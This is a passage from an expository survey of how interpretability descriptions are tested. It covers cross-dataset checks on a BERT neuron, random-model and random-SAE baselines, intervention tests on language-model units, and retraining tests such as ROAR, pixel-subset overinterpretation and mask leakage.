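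## Tests on trained models: other data, random baselines and interventions

Researchers who describe a unit in an ordinary trained model have no known correct description to compare theirs with, so they test it indirectly. They can run other data through the model and check whether the description still fits. They can apply the same method to a random baseline, where any score that measures learning should drop sharply. Or they can change the unit's activation and check whether the output changes as the description suggests.

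### One neuron and four datasets

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe a neuron that appears to respond to different things depending on the dataset. The neuron is number 221 in the last layer of the language model BERT. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the ones that activated it most were about the meaning of a song. Among passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences began with a date and described an event. Among sentences from novels, the top ones described someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have found a clear description of the neuron and had no reason to doubt it.

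To see how common this was, they collected 624,712 sentences from four datasets: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia passages, a larger random sample of Wikipedia, and a sample of BookCorpus, a collection of online novels. For each of 25 randomly chosen neurons and 33 random directions, they took the ten sentences with the highest values. They mixed these sets with 29 sets of ten random sentences, and two annotators looked for patterns in each set. A pattern could be anything the sentences shared, such as a topic, a phrase or their length. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from but not whether its sentences were random.

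| Set of ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The patterns among top sentences are real in the sense that random sentences show them much less often, but they often changed with the dataset. Each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four datasets, whereas a neuron with one stable meaning would have one. The samples were small. The 80% figure comes from 25 sets, only five of them Quora questions, and both annotators found a pattern in just three of the six BookCorpus sets.

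The result for random directions weakens the premise at least as much. A direction with random weights has no special role in the network, yet people found patterns in its top sentences as often as in a neuron's. A clear pattern is therefore poor evidence that training gave a unit a particular meaning.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three compatible explanations. One is that each dataset covers only a small part of English. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from BERT's activations, so the datasets mostly occupy different regions of the activation space. The sentences farthest along a direction in one region may therefore differ from those farthest along it in another.

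This explains the differences between datasets but not the patterns themselves. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute those partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The ten sentences farthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours that have something in common. Similarly, the ten towns farthest to the north-east of a country may share a dialect, but that doesn't mean "north-east" encodes a dialect. The remaining explanation is annotator error. At least one annotator saw a pattern in about half of the random sets, which suggests how large that error could be.

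Some meanings hold across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word becomes steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rises. This happened for 27.0% of neuron-word pairs in BookCorpus and 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages. For 5.9% of pairs, the frequency moved in the same direction in both datasets, compared with about 3% expected if the trends were unrelated. Most of the trends, however, appeared in only one dataset.

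Wikipedia and BookCorpus are also BERT's training data. Using training data is therefore not enough to prevent the illusion, because a sample from one part of that data can be as misleading as text from outside it. This is one reason some later work measures activation over a model's whole training distribution.

BERT is tiny by present standards, but the study's main recommendation, to test descriptions on several datasets, still applies to larger models. *NeuronScope* (2026), which describes neurons in three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, combines text from chat conversations and web pages that strongly activates the neurons. It also counts the concepts associated with each neuron instead of assuming there is only one.

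### Looking below the top activations

The method looked only at the top ten questions, which are 0.006% of the Quora dataset, so the BERT result could be due to the method rather than the data. Work from 2025 makes this objection precise.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron that is active only on pets. They test four possible descriptions of it on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. *Recall* is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the description, divided by the number that activate the neuron. *Precision* is the same number divided by the number of pictures that fit the description. *Intersection over union* (IoU) is the same number divided by the number of pictures that activate the neuron, fit the description, or both.

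| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the correct description of a unit is "pet", checking descriptions only against the inputs that activate the unit most measures recall, and "animal" scores as well as "pet". If precision is used instead, the overly narrow "dog" scores as well as "pet". Of the three measures, only IoU gives "pet" a higher score than both alternatives.

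Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two checks and applied them to 18 scoring methods, most of them from earlier studies. A score should fall when they randomly remove half of the correct labels, as if the description were too narrow, and when they add extra labels, as if it were too broad. Only five methods passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, F1 (which combines precision and recall), IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall failed, and so did scores that use a mixture of top-activating and random inputs, a common choice for language models.

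Testing a description on random inputs can hide the fact that it is too broad. Suppose a latent is active on one text in a thousand, and its description fits that text and nine others in the thousand. A test might use 50 texts that activate the latent and 50 random ones that don't. On average, the description would wrongly fit fewer than one of the random texts, so its accuracy would be above 99%. Yet the latent would be inactive on nine out of ten texts that fit the description.

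*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that different concepts tend to occupy different parts of a neuron's activation range. Its examples from the bottom, middle and top differ in content. This evidence is only qualitative, but it suggests that a correct description of the top activations can cover just one of several concepts.

Sampling the full range of activations would have helped with BERT, but not enough. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations from pairs of datasets, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, every top sentence from one dataset activated the neuron more than any from the other. Pooling two such datasets could leave one of the patterns out of the top activations, and only a sample of lower activations would show it. But no sample of Quora questions would show how neuron 221 responds to statements that begin with a date, because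 the dataset contains only questions. Investigators therefore need both varied data and the full range of activations.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, give each description four scores instead of one:

- *Clarity* compares texts that a language model writes from the description with ordinary texts. If *p* is the probability that a text of the first kind activates the unit more than one of the second kind, clarity is |2*p* − 1|. It is 0 when the activations overlap completely and 1 when they are fully separate.
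- *Responsiveness* uses the same formula on natural texts, after a language model has judged which of them express the concept.
- *Purity* uses these judgements too, but it falls when unrelated texts are among those that activate the unit most.
- *Faithfulness* measures the unit's effect on the output. If a share *R*₀ of the model's continuations express the concept when the unit is switched off, and amplifying the unit raises this to at most *R*, the score is (*R* − *R*₀)/(1 − *R*₀).

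Disagreements between these scores can be informative. One unit responds to the idiom "under someone's belt", but its description was "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the description was close to what activated the unit in natural text, so a test on natural text alone would not have revealed the mistake. Clarity was low because sentences written from the word "belt" did not activate the unit.

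Puri and colleagues also examined neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose descriptions came from a pipeline built around *simulation scoring*, in which a language model predicts a neuron's activations from its description. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Many descriptions with high simulation scores had low purity. Keeping only the tenth of descriptions with the highest simulation scores barely improved clarity and responsiveness, and it made purity worse. A pipeline that picks descriptions by one score can therefore favor descriptions with flaws that the score doesn't detect.

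### The same pipeline on a random network

Even a score that passes these checks measures only how well a description fits a unit, not whether the unit reflects anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by applying a standard SAE pipeline to untrained language models.

They used Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with three random versions. The first had the model's weights from the start of training. The second had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The third was randomized in the same way as the second but kept the trained word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters and leaves the model. As a control, they ran the trained model with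 new random noise in place of the incoming word vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

They trained SAEs on the activations of each version, using 100 million tokens of text. They had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE and take Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing test on marked tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. On standard measures of reconstruction quality, the trained and random versions were also closer to each other than either was to the control.

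The high scores may come from correct descriptions. In the random models, latents tended to respond to one token or a few, so a description such as "the word 'river'" could accurately state what the representation encodes. A random network scrambles its input but doesn't erase it, just as Hermann and Lampinen's untrained image classifiers still encoded colour. The description would be wrong only if it were taken to mean that the model learned the encoding, since the model was never trained.

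A short calculation shows why an SAE can find clean latents in a random layer. Suppose that the layer's input is a sparse sum of directions, *s*₁*v*₁ + *s*₂*v*₂ + … , and the layer multiplies it by a table of random weights *W*. The result is

*s*₁(*Wv*₁) + *s*₂(*Wv*₂) + … .

The directions have changed, but the strengths are the same and most are still zero, so any sparse structure in the word vectors survives. Real layers also apply nonlinear steps, and Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that these steps can make activations easier to describe as sparse sums. They leave open whether random language models mainly preserve sparse structure or create it. The SAE also learns from text, so regularities in that text can shape its latents even when the model has learned nothing.

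These results may not generalise to all models. In the smallest Pythia model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. Heap and colleagues also cite Bricken and colleagues (2023), who found that the scores did separate trained from random one-layer models, and a study of chess models in which SAEs extracted much more from trained networks. They suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts are not necessarily rare, so a sparse method might not find them in the raw input.

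Heap and colleagues did find an effect of training with a simple additional measurement of how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, this spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In the random models it stayed low. They therefore claim only that an average interpretability score cannot show that SAEs find learned features in trained models, not that SAEs find none. They recommend also running every such pipeline on a randomised copy of the model.

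### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead of the model. Before that, they tested ordinary SAEs on planted features. They generated 100-dimensional activations, each the sum of about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200. Every SAE had the correct number of latents and the correct target for how many should be active.

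In the more realistic version, some directions were common and others rare. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them the most frequent ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design, BatchTopK, recovered only three out of 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance.

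The wrong directions can still give good reconstruction because 3,200 directions are crowded into 100 dimensions, so many different combinations of about 20 directions come close to the same point. Korznikov and colleagues note that earlier theory predicts this problem, since good reconstruction determines the true directions only under extra conditions. They attribute TopK's success to its stricter limit on the number of active latents. The planted features were independent, unlike those in real text, but TopK also did best on a second artificial dataset with correlated features.

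Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so the test there compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions. With a *frozen decoder*, the directions in the dictionary are random and never change. With a *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine what activates each latent are random, and the SAE learns only thresholds and directions. With a *soft-frozen decoder*, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

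The table gives results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. Sparse probing measures how well a single latent predicts a concept such as sentiment or language, and guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without disturbing others. For example, a successful edit would make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

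| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues report interpretability scores of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for the trained SAE, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current measures aren't enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

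The second half of this conclusion is better supported than the first. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure, and the summary figures use the best baseline for each one. The soft-frozen decoder, for example, does well on causal editing but is the weaker of the two frozen decoders on probing. When Korznikov and colleagues repeated the tests with three random seeds on three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. On a later layer of Gemma, one trained SAE scored 0.813 on probing and its best baseline scored 0.736, so the baseline's gain over the guessing level of 0.5 was about a quarter smaller. The interpretability scores come from a single run.

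The soft-frozen decoder also has a great deal of room to learn. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point, but it can still reach a similarity of up to 0.6 to another direction at right angles to that point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues also tested tighter limits. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, causal editing fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 and probing from 0.659 to 0.637, so the extra room explains at most part of the result. But when they chose at random what activates each latent and kept it fixed, only about 30% of the latents had interpretability scores above 0.7.

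Korznikov and colleagues defend testing SAE latents individually, even if latents are meaningful in groups, because people label and manipulate them one at a time. When they repeated the probing test with five latents instead of one, the trained SAEs beat the best baselines by only 3.0–7.9%. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a judgment of SAEs themselves.

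### Whether the same latents come back

If latents are units that a model uses, a second SAE trained on the same model should find them again. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) summarises three earlier studies of this question. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with different random starting points learned substantially different latents from the same data. Lan and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by the latents were still similar, even across language models. Gerasimov and colleagues reconciled these results by finding that the latents that did not recur contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they fell into small groups whose shared space did recur.

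This pattern suggests that an SAE can describe the same information in several ways. For instance, a representation with two features can be written as

*av*₁ + *bv*₂ = ½(*a* + *b*)(*v*₁ + *v*₂) + ½(*a* − *b*)(*v*₁ − *v*₂).

One SAE might find latents for *v*₁ and *v*₂, while another might find latents for their sum and difference. SAEs are trained to keep few latents active, which favours the first pair if the features usually occur separately, because then one latent is enough. If the features nearly always occur together with similar strengths, a single latent for the sum can replace two separate ones. People would describe the two sets of latents differently, though the representation encodes the same information in both cases. More than one list of latent descriptions can therefore be accurate.

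Ghosh and colleagues tested how the reproducibility of SAE latents depends on the amount of training data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and matched their latents one to one with those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the latents met a strict matching criterion with 5 million activations, and 29% did with 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference SAE's even with much less data. Interpretability scores didn't consistently improve with more data, and in several settings they were higher with less. So an SAE can do well on the usual tests even when most of its latents have no close counterpart in the reference SAE.

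Choosing activations that were far apart from each other, instead of sampling them at random, raised interpretability scores in 79% of comparisons but made reconstruction worse.

They also prove that SAEs trained on a fixed fraction of the data and on all of it will eventually find the same latents, but only under several assumptions, including that every best solution contains the same set of directions. The earlier work on random starting points gives reason to doubt this assumption for many latents in language models.

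### Changing a unit and observing the output

A description that fits every dataset can still be a poor guide to what a unit does. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a finding by Paulo and colleagues that several input-based scores correlated negatively with an intervention-based score. The "trade war" example comes from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' own comparison of descriptions based on inputs and outputs, which covered about 12,000 neurons and SAE latents in four language models.

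A description passed the input test if the five sentences meant to activate the unit produced higher average activation than the five that were not. For the output test, the model continued short openings such as "I think" while Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified either the unit or one of two randomly chosen units. A random guess at which of the three sets of text matched the description would be right a third of the time, which gives a baseline.

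For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 85.6% of descriptions based on activating inputs passed the input test, compared with 71.2% of those based on *projection* of the neuron's direction onto next-token scores and 74% of those based on *amplification* of the neuron.

The ranking was different on the output test. For SAE latents in Gemma-2's residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its results), 49.2% of the descriptions based on activating inputs passed, compared with 56.5% of those based on projection and 54.9% of those based on amplification.

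On Gemma-2, combining the methods improved on the best single method by 6–10%. Among the single methods, only a more elaborate version of the input method, which generates several descriptions and keeps the one with the best simulation score, beat the combinations. Its descriptions passed the input test for 89.8% of the Llama neurons, compared with 86.2% for the combination that gave the describing model the evidence from all three methods.

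To find out why combining helps, Gur-Arieh and colleagues read the input and projection descriptions of 100 Gemma latents that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the latents. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23%, the projection description was a more general version of the input description. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. So for more than half of these latents, the projection description added to the input description or disagreed with it.

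Part of the gain may also come from how the tests work. A sentence counts as strongly activating if it contains at least one activating token, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer description gives the language model more chances to write such a sentence. The input test also can't detect a description that is too narrow. If a neuron that responds to pets were described as "dog", the description would pass, because sentences about dogs activate the neuron. The output test is noisy, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on next tokens may work poorly for units that are hard to describe in words, such as those that track a token's position.

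Output descriptions can also help find inputs that activate latents that seem dead, meaning inactive on an entire dataset. In some of the Gemma SAEs, up to 29% of the latents were dead by this definition. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 dead latents and used projection and amplification to find tokens related to each one. From these tokens they built about 1,600 prompts per latent, some written by a language model and most made of random combinations of the tokens. In the residual stream, 62% of the dead latents became active on at least one of their prompts, compared with only 9.1% in the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. In 73% of the successful cases, a single token after the usual start marker was enough to activate the latent.

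With so many prompts, one success is weak evidence that a latent's description is right. But it shows that the latent was not dead and that the original dataset lacked the input needed to activate it. This is the same coverage problem as with neuron 221, except that here an investigator would have concluded that the unit responds to nothing.

Holding a latent at high activation until the text changes shows that its direction *can* influence the output, but not that the model relies on the latent at ordinary strengths. Establishing that would require switching the latent off while the model processes normal text and measuring how its predictions change. Random baselines matter here too, since even Korznikov and colleagues' dictionary of fixed random directions scored 0.554 on causal editing, compared with 0.720 for the trained one.

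## Retraining on data reduced to the selected features

Researchers can also change a model's training data instead of its units. They select features in every training image, train a new model on those features alone, and test it on images reduced in the same way. If the selected features are real patterns in the data, the new model should do well, and a model trained on everything except those features should do worse.

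A trained classifier may fail on a masked image that is 90% grey only because its training images never contained so much grey. Retraining on such images makes it more likely that a loss of accuracy comes from missing information, but researchers then measure a different model from the one they wanted to explain. Below, the *first model* is the one whose features a method selects, and the *new model* is the one trained on the reduced images.

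### Keeping 5% of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as ships, birds and cats. They ran the backward selection behind sufficient input subsets on every training and test image, kept the 5% of pixels it masked last (about 51 of 1,024), and set the rest to zero. The selection preserved the first model's confidence in its predicted class, whether or not that class was correct, so the true labels could not affect which test pixels were kept. They then trained new models on the reduced training images with their true labels.

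The table gives the accuracy of three standard architectures on the CIFAR-10 test images, in per cent.

| Model and images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, full images | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |
| First model, selected 5% | 92.5 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| First model, random 5% | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| New model, selected 5% | 92.5 | 95.0 | 92.6 |
| New model, random 5% | 50.3 | 51.3 | 53.7 |

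The new models lost almost no accuracy when they trained on the selected pixels, but scored only about 50% when they trained on random ones. People see the selected pixels as scattered dots. Four participants identified 19.2% of the images when shown the selected 5% of pixels, 40.0% when shown 30%, and 68.2% when shown half, compared with about 94% for full images. Comparing the participants with the new models favours the models, because they trained on 50,000 reduced images and the participants had no practice. The first models had no practice with reduced images either, but the procedure had chosen pixels that suited them.

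Carter and colleagues call this *overinterpretation*, when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people. They conclude that the subsets are valid statistical patterns in CIFAR-10, because models trained on them succeed on new images.

The result for ImageNet is weaker. Its photographs are much larger, and the full search would take about 4 billion evaluations per image, so the researchers used gradients to mask 100 pixels at a time. They kept 10% of the pixels. A new Inception v3 network trained on the selected pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for the first model on full images. A network trained on random pixels reached 64.5%, so selecting the pixels added only about 7 percentage points, compared with about 40 on CIFAR-10.

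The gap even reverses for Inception v3 when an answer counts as correct if the true class is among the model's five best guesses. It scored 83.7% with selected pixels and 85.4% with random ones, probably because the selection preserves the first model's best guess but loses information about the alternatives. ResNet50 scored higher with selected pixels on both measures, but the lead shrank from 10 points to 1.4 when five guesses were allowed.

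Carter and colleagues also looked at where the sufficient pixels were. In ImageNet photographs, many lay near the border. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and for a giant panda, they included bamboo. The network may rely on backgrounds, but some of this border pattern may also come from the search. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet20 subsets clustered along the bottom edge only because of how the procedure broke ties, and random tie-breaking moved them towards the centre. The gradient-based search also produced subsets near the edges on CIFAR-10. Each subset is sufficient for the model, but another search would have found a different one.

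### Subsets that trained models misread

Other models trained on the same data mostly don't recognise the subsets one model selects, though they might be expected to if the subsets are patterns in the data. One ResNet18 classified its own test subsets with 94.8% accuracy. On the same subsets, a second ResNet18 with a different random start reached 25.8%, a VGG16 27.5% and a ResNet20 29.2%. Yet new models of any architecture learned from these subsets without difficulty. The next table shows the accuracy of new models, grouped by the model that selected the pixels.

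| Pixels selected by | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| ResNet18 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| VGG16 | 92.1 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| None (full images) | 92.5 | 95.2 | 93.7 |

Carter and colleagues explain that CIFAR-10 contains many patterns that predict the class, and each trained model uses only some of them. A new model can learn whichever patterns remain in its training images. Their ensembles of several networks needed larger subsets than single networks did, which they take as a sign that an ensemble combines separate signals.

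Accuracy in the table also depends far more on which model selected the pixels than on which model learned from them. A ResNet18 is normally more accurate than a ResNet20, but not on pixels selected by a ResNet20. The ResNet20 is more accurate on 5% of an image selected by a ResNet18 than on the whole image. The improvement is larger on test images with artificial noise, blur and similar damage, where accuracy rises from 69.4% to 75.1%. Deleting pixels can't add information about a photograph, so the improvement must come from the choice of pixels. The ResNet18 had already analysed the full image, and its choice of pixels seems to convey how it classified the image.

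### Removing the important pixels

The best-known retraining test works in the other direction. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) to compare attribution methods:

1. Train a model and use an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
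3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

A better ranking should make accuracy fall faster. Two control rankings don't use the model. One ranks pixels at random, and the other uses a Sobel filter to rank edges highly.

Removing a random 90% of the pixels from ImageNet photographs reduced the original model's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new model trained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from unfamiliar inputs rather than lost information.

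The table shows the accuracy of new models trained on images with the highest-ranked 90% of pixels removed. Lower accuracy counts as better. Food-101 contains photographs of dishes, and Birdsnap contains photographs of birds.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 76.7 | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edges (Sobel) | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
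| Gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

Three popular methods did worse than a random ranking on every dataset. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the gradients from 15 noisy copies of an image, did far better. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the popular methods are no better than guessing at finding the important pixels. They regard the other two methods' success as important progress, but leave explaining it to future research.

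They checked ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label. Each input was

*x* = *az*/10 + *dη* + *ε*/10,

where the label depends on whether *z* is positive, *η* is a disturbance, *ε* is noise, and the weights *a* are zero for all but the first four features. They then removed the twelve uninformative features first, which they call the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it stayed level until the informative features began to go.

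The disturbance *η* affects all 16 features, so a linear model can use the twelve uninformative ones to estimate it and subtract it. They are suppressor variables, like the white card that helped to correct for the lighting in a skin photograph. The first model can depend on them heavily, and the early fall in the test without retraining correctly reflects this, although Hooker and colleagues count it as a mistake that retraining corrects. A new model cancels *η* another way, using the four features that remain. ROAR therefore measures whether the remaining features are enough to learn the task, not whether the first model used the removed ones.

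Redundancy causes a similar problem, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a skin-cancer classifier depends entirely on rulers, and doctors who lay down a ruler also mark the skin with ink. If researchers remove the rulers and retrain, the new model can learn from the ink and score just as well, which would wrongly make the rulers look unimportant to the first model. Removing more and more pixels can reveal redundancy, because accuracy drops once every copy of the information is gone, but it doesn't show which copy the first model used.

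### When the mask gives away the class

A new model can learn from which pixels are missing, although both kinds of retraining assume that it learns only from the pixel values that remain. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example in which the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method highlights the object, and ROAR replaces it with grey. Every image with an object on the left then has a grey patch on the left. The new model can classify the images perfectly from the patch, so accuracy doesn't fall and the good method gets a bad score.

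They make this precise with mutual information, *I*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let *C* be the class, *M* the mask that records which pixels are missing, and *x*′ the altered image. Then

*I*(*x*′; *C*) = *I*(*x*′; *C* | *M*) + *I*(*M*; *C*) − *I*(*M*; *C* | *x*′).

The left side limits how accurate a new model can be. The first term on the right is the information that the pixel values add once the mask is known, which is what researchers want to measure. The second is the information in the mask itself. The third reduces the mask's contribution if the mask is hard to work out from the altered image. When every missing pixel has the same recognisable colour, the mask is easy to read from the image, so the third term is zero and the mask's full contribution remains.

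Rong and colleagues measured the size of the leak on CIFAR-10 by training a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. With masks from Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images. They also trained a small network to identify which pixels had been filled in, and it made almost no mistakes.

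Leakage makes a selection look better when a new model trains on the selected pixels, and worse when a new model trains on the remaining ones. The popular methods may therefore have scored poorly in Hooker and colleagues' benchmark because their masks reveal the class, rather than because they pick unimportant pixels.

A result from the Birdsnap experiments fits this explanation. Hooker and colleagues also trained new models on only a small share of the pixels. When the pixels were ranked by Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies, the models reached 65.4% accuracy with the top 10%, 64.5% with the bottom 10%, and about 38% with a random 10%. It would be strange if the most and least important pixels were almost equally informative and both far more informative than a random selection. Part of the reason may be that these scores have signs, so the lowest-ranked pixels include those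 with the strongest evidence against a class. But the masks may also reveal the class in both cases.

A selection procedure can learn to exploit the leak. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied methods that train two networks together, one to select features and another to classify the input from the selection. They set one such method, L2X, to select a single pixel from each handwritten digit, and the second network identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy. Most of that information must come from the pixel's position, because the value of one pixel can't contain enough to identify the digit so reliably. The selecting network recognises the digit from the full image and then picks, say, one position for every 3 and another for every 7. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as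 classes, a method that favours small selections never needs more than one feature per input for its best strategy.

The same trick can hide a feature that every prediction depends on. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital predicts the risk of death for patients with chest pain. If a blood test for heart injury is abnormal, a heart scan is most informative, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. The selecting network can show the scan when the blood test is abnormal and the X-ray when it is normal. The second network can then infer the blood result from which of the two it receives, so the blood test never has to be selected. On three artificial datasets with this structure, L2X selected the deciding feature in only 24% to 62% of cases.

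### Controls that could settle the puzzle

Leakage would explain why models trained on full images misclassify the CIFAR-10 subsets while new models learn from them. There are more than 10⁸⁶ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, and only ten are needed to encode ten classes. Backward selection chooses pixels that support the first model's predicted class, so their positions can follow that class closely, even though the method isn't designed to create a code. A new model of any architecture can learn the code from 50,000 labelled reduced images, but a model trained on full images has had no chance to learn it. Leakage would also explain why new models are about as accurate as the model that selected the pixels, since they would be recovering its predictions from the pixel positions.

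The evidence doesn't prove this. The selected pixel values could also carry the answer, for instance if the procedure kept mainly blue pixels whenever the first model saw a ship. And a model trained on full images might fail on the subsets only because it has never seen an image that is 95% blank. The first model's success on its own subsets is ambiguous too. It never trained on reduced images, so it can't have learned a code from them. But the procedure searched for pixels that keep this particular model confident, so it may have found a peculiar response to mostly blank images rather than the features the model uses on ordinary ones. Blanking most of an image is a very large alteration, even though Carter and colleagues stress that their subsets contain only original pixels, unlike adversarial examples, which deceive a model with altered ones.

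Several controls would help to separate these explanations:

- *Masks alone.* Researchers could train a new model on the positions of the selected pixels without their values, as Rong and colleagues did for attribution masks. High accuracy would show that the positions are enough.
- *Random masks in training.* Jethani and colleagues train their evaluating model, EVAL-X, on inputs in which each feature is kept or hidden at random, and then test it on the selected features. The model gets used to missing pixels but has no chance to learn a code. For L2X's single pixels, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, close to guessing.
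- *Shared mistakes.* On test images that the first model gets wrong, a new model that reads its answer should make the same mistake.
- *A wrong target.* Researchers could run the selection for a class chosen at random instead of the predicted one. If a new model then learned to name the chosen class, the selection would be creating the signal.

Carter and colleagues trained new models on random 5% subsets of pixels, which is most of what the control with random masks requires. But they report these models' accuracy only on random subsets and full images, not on the selected subsets. Accuracy near 95% on the selected subsets would have been strong evidence that the pixel values matter. Low accuracy would be harder to interpret, because these models reached only about 50% on random subsets and may have learned too little to classify an image from an unusual subset of its pixels.

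EVAL-X also misses some faulty selections. It detects those that encode the answer in the positions of the selected features, but not those whose contents predict the answer even though the classifier didn't use them. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) built explanations of text classifiers by choosing words that are statistically associated with the predicted label, whether or not the classifier had used them. On film reviews, ten such words gave an EVAL-X accuracy of 83.7%, high enough to pass the test's cutoff for leaks. For example, if a classifier calls a review positive because of its length, this procedure could still select "wonderful" and "superb" and pass the test.

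Puli et al. (2024), in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, define the problem more generally. They call an explanation "encoding" (a different sense from a representation that encodes a feature) if knowing which features the method selected gives information about the label beyond what the selected values give. An explanation without such a leak includes all the informative inputs that produced it. They prove that neither ROAR nor EVAL-X reliably ranks explanations without a leak above those with one, and they propose a score, STRIPE-X, that does. When they prompted a language model to explain the sentiment of film reviews without leaking the answer in this way, its explanations still leaked it.

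### Filling the gaps less visibly

Another remedy is to make the mask hard to see. Rong and colleagues replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes it much harder to tell which pixels are original. Direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 and diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbours are also missing, the method solves for all the missing pixels together.

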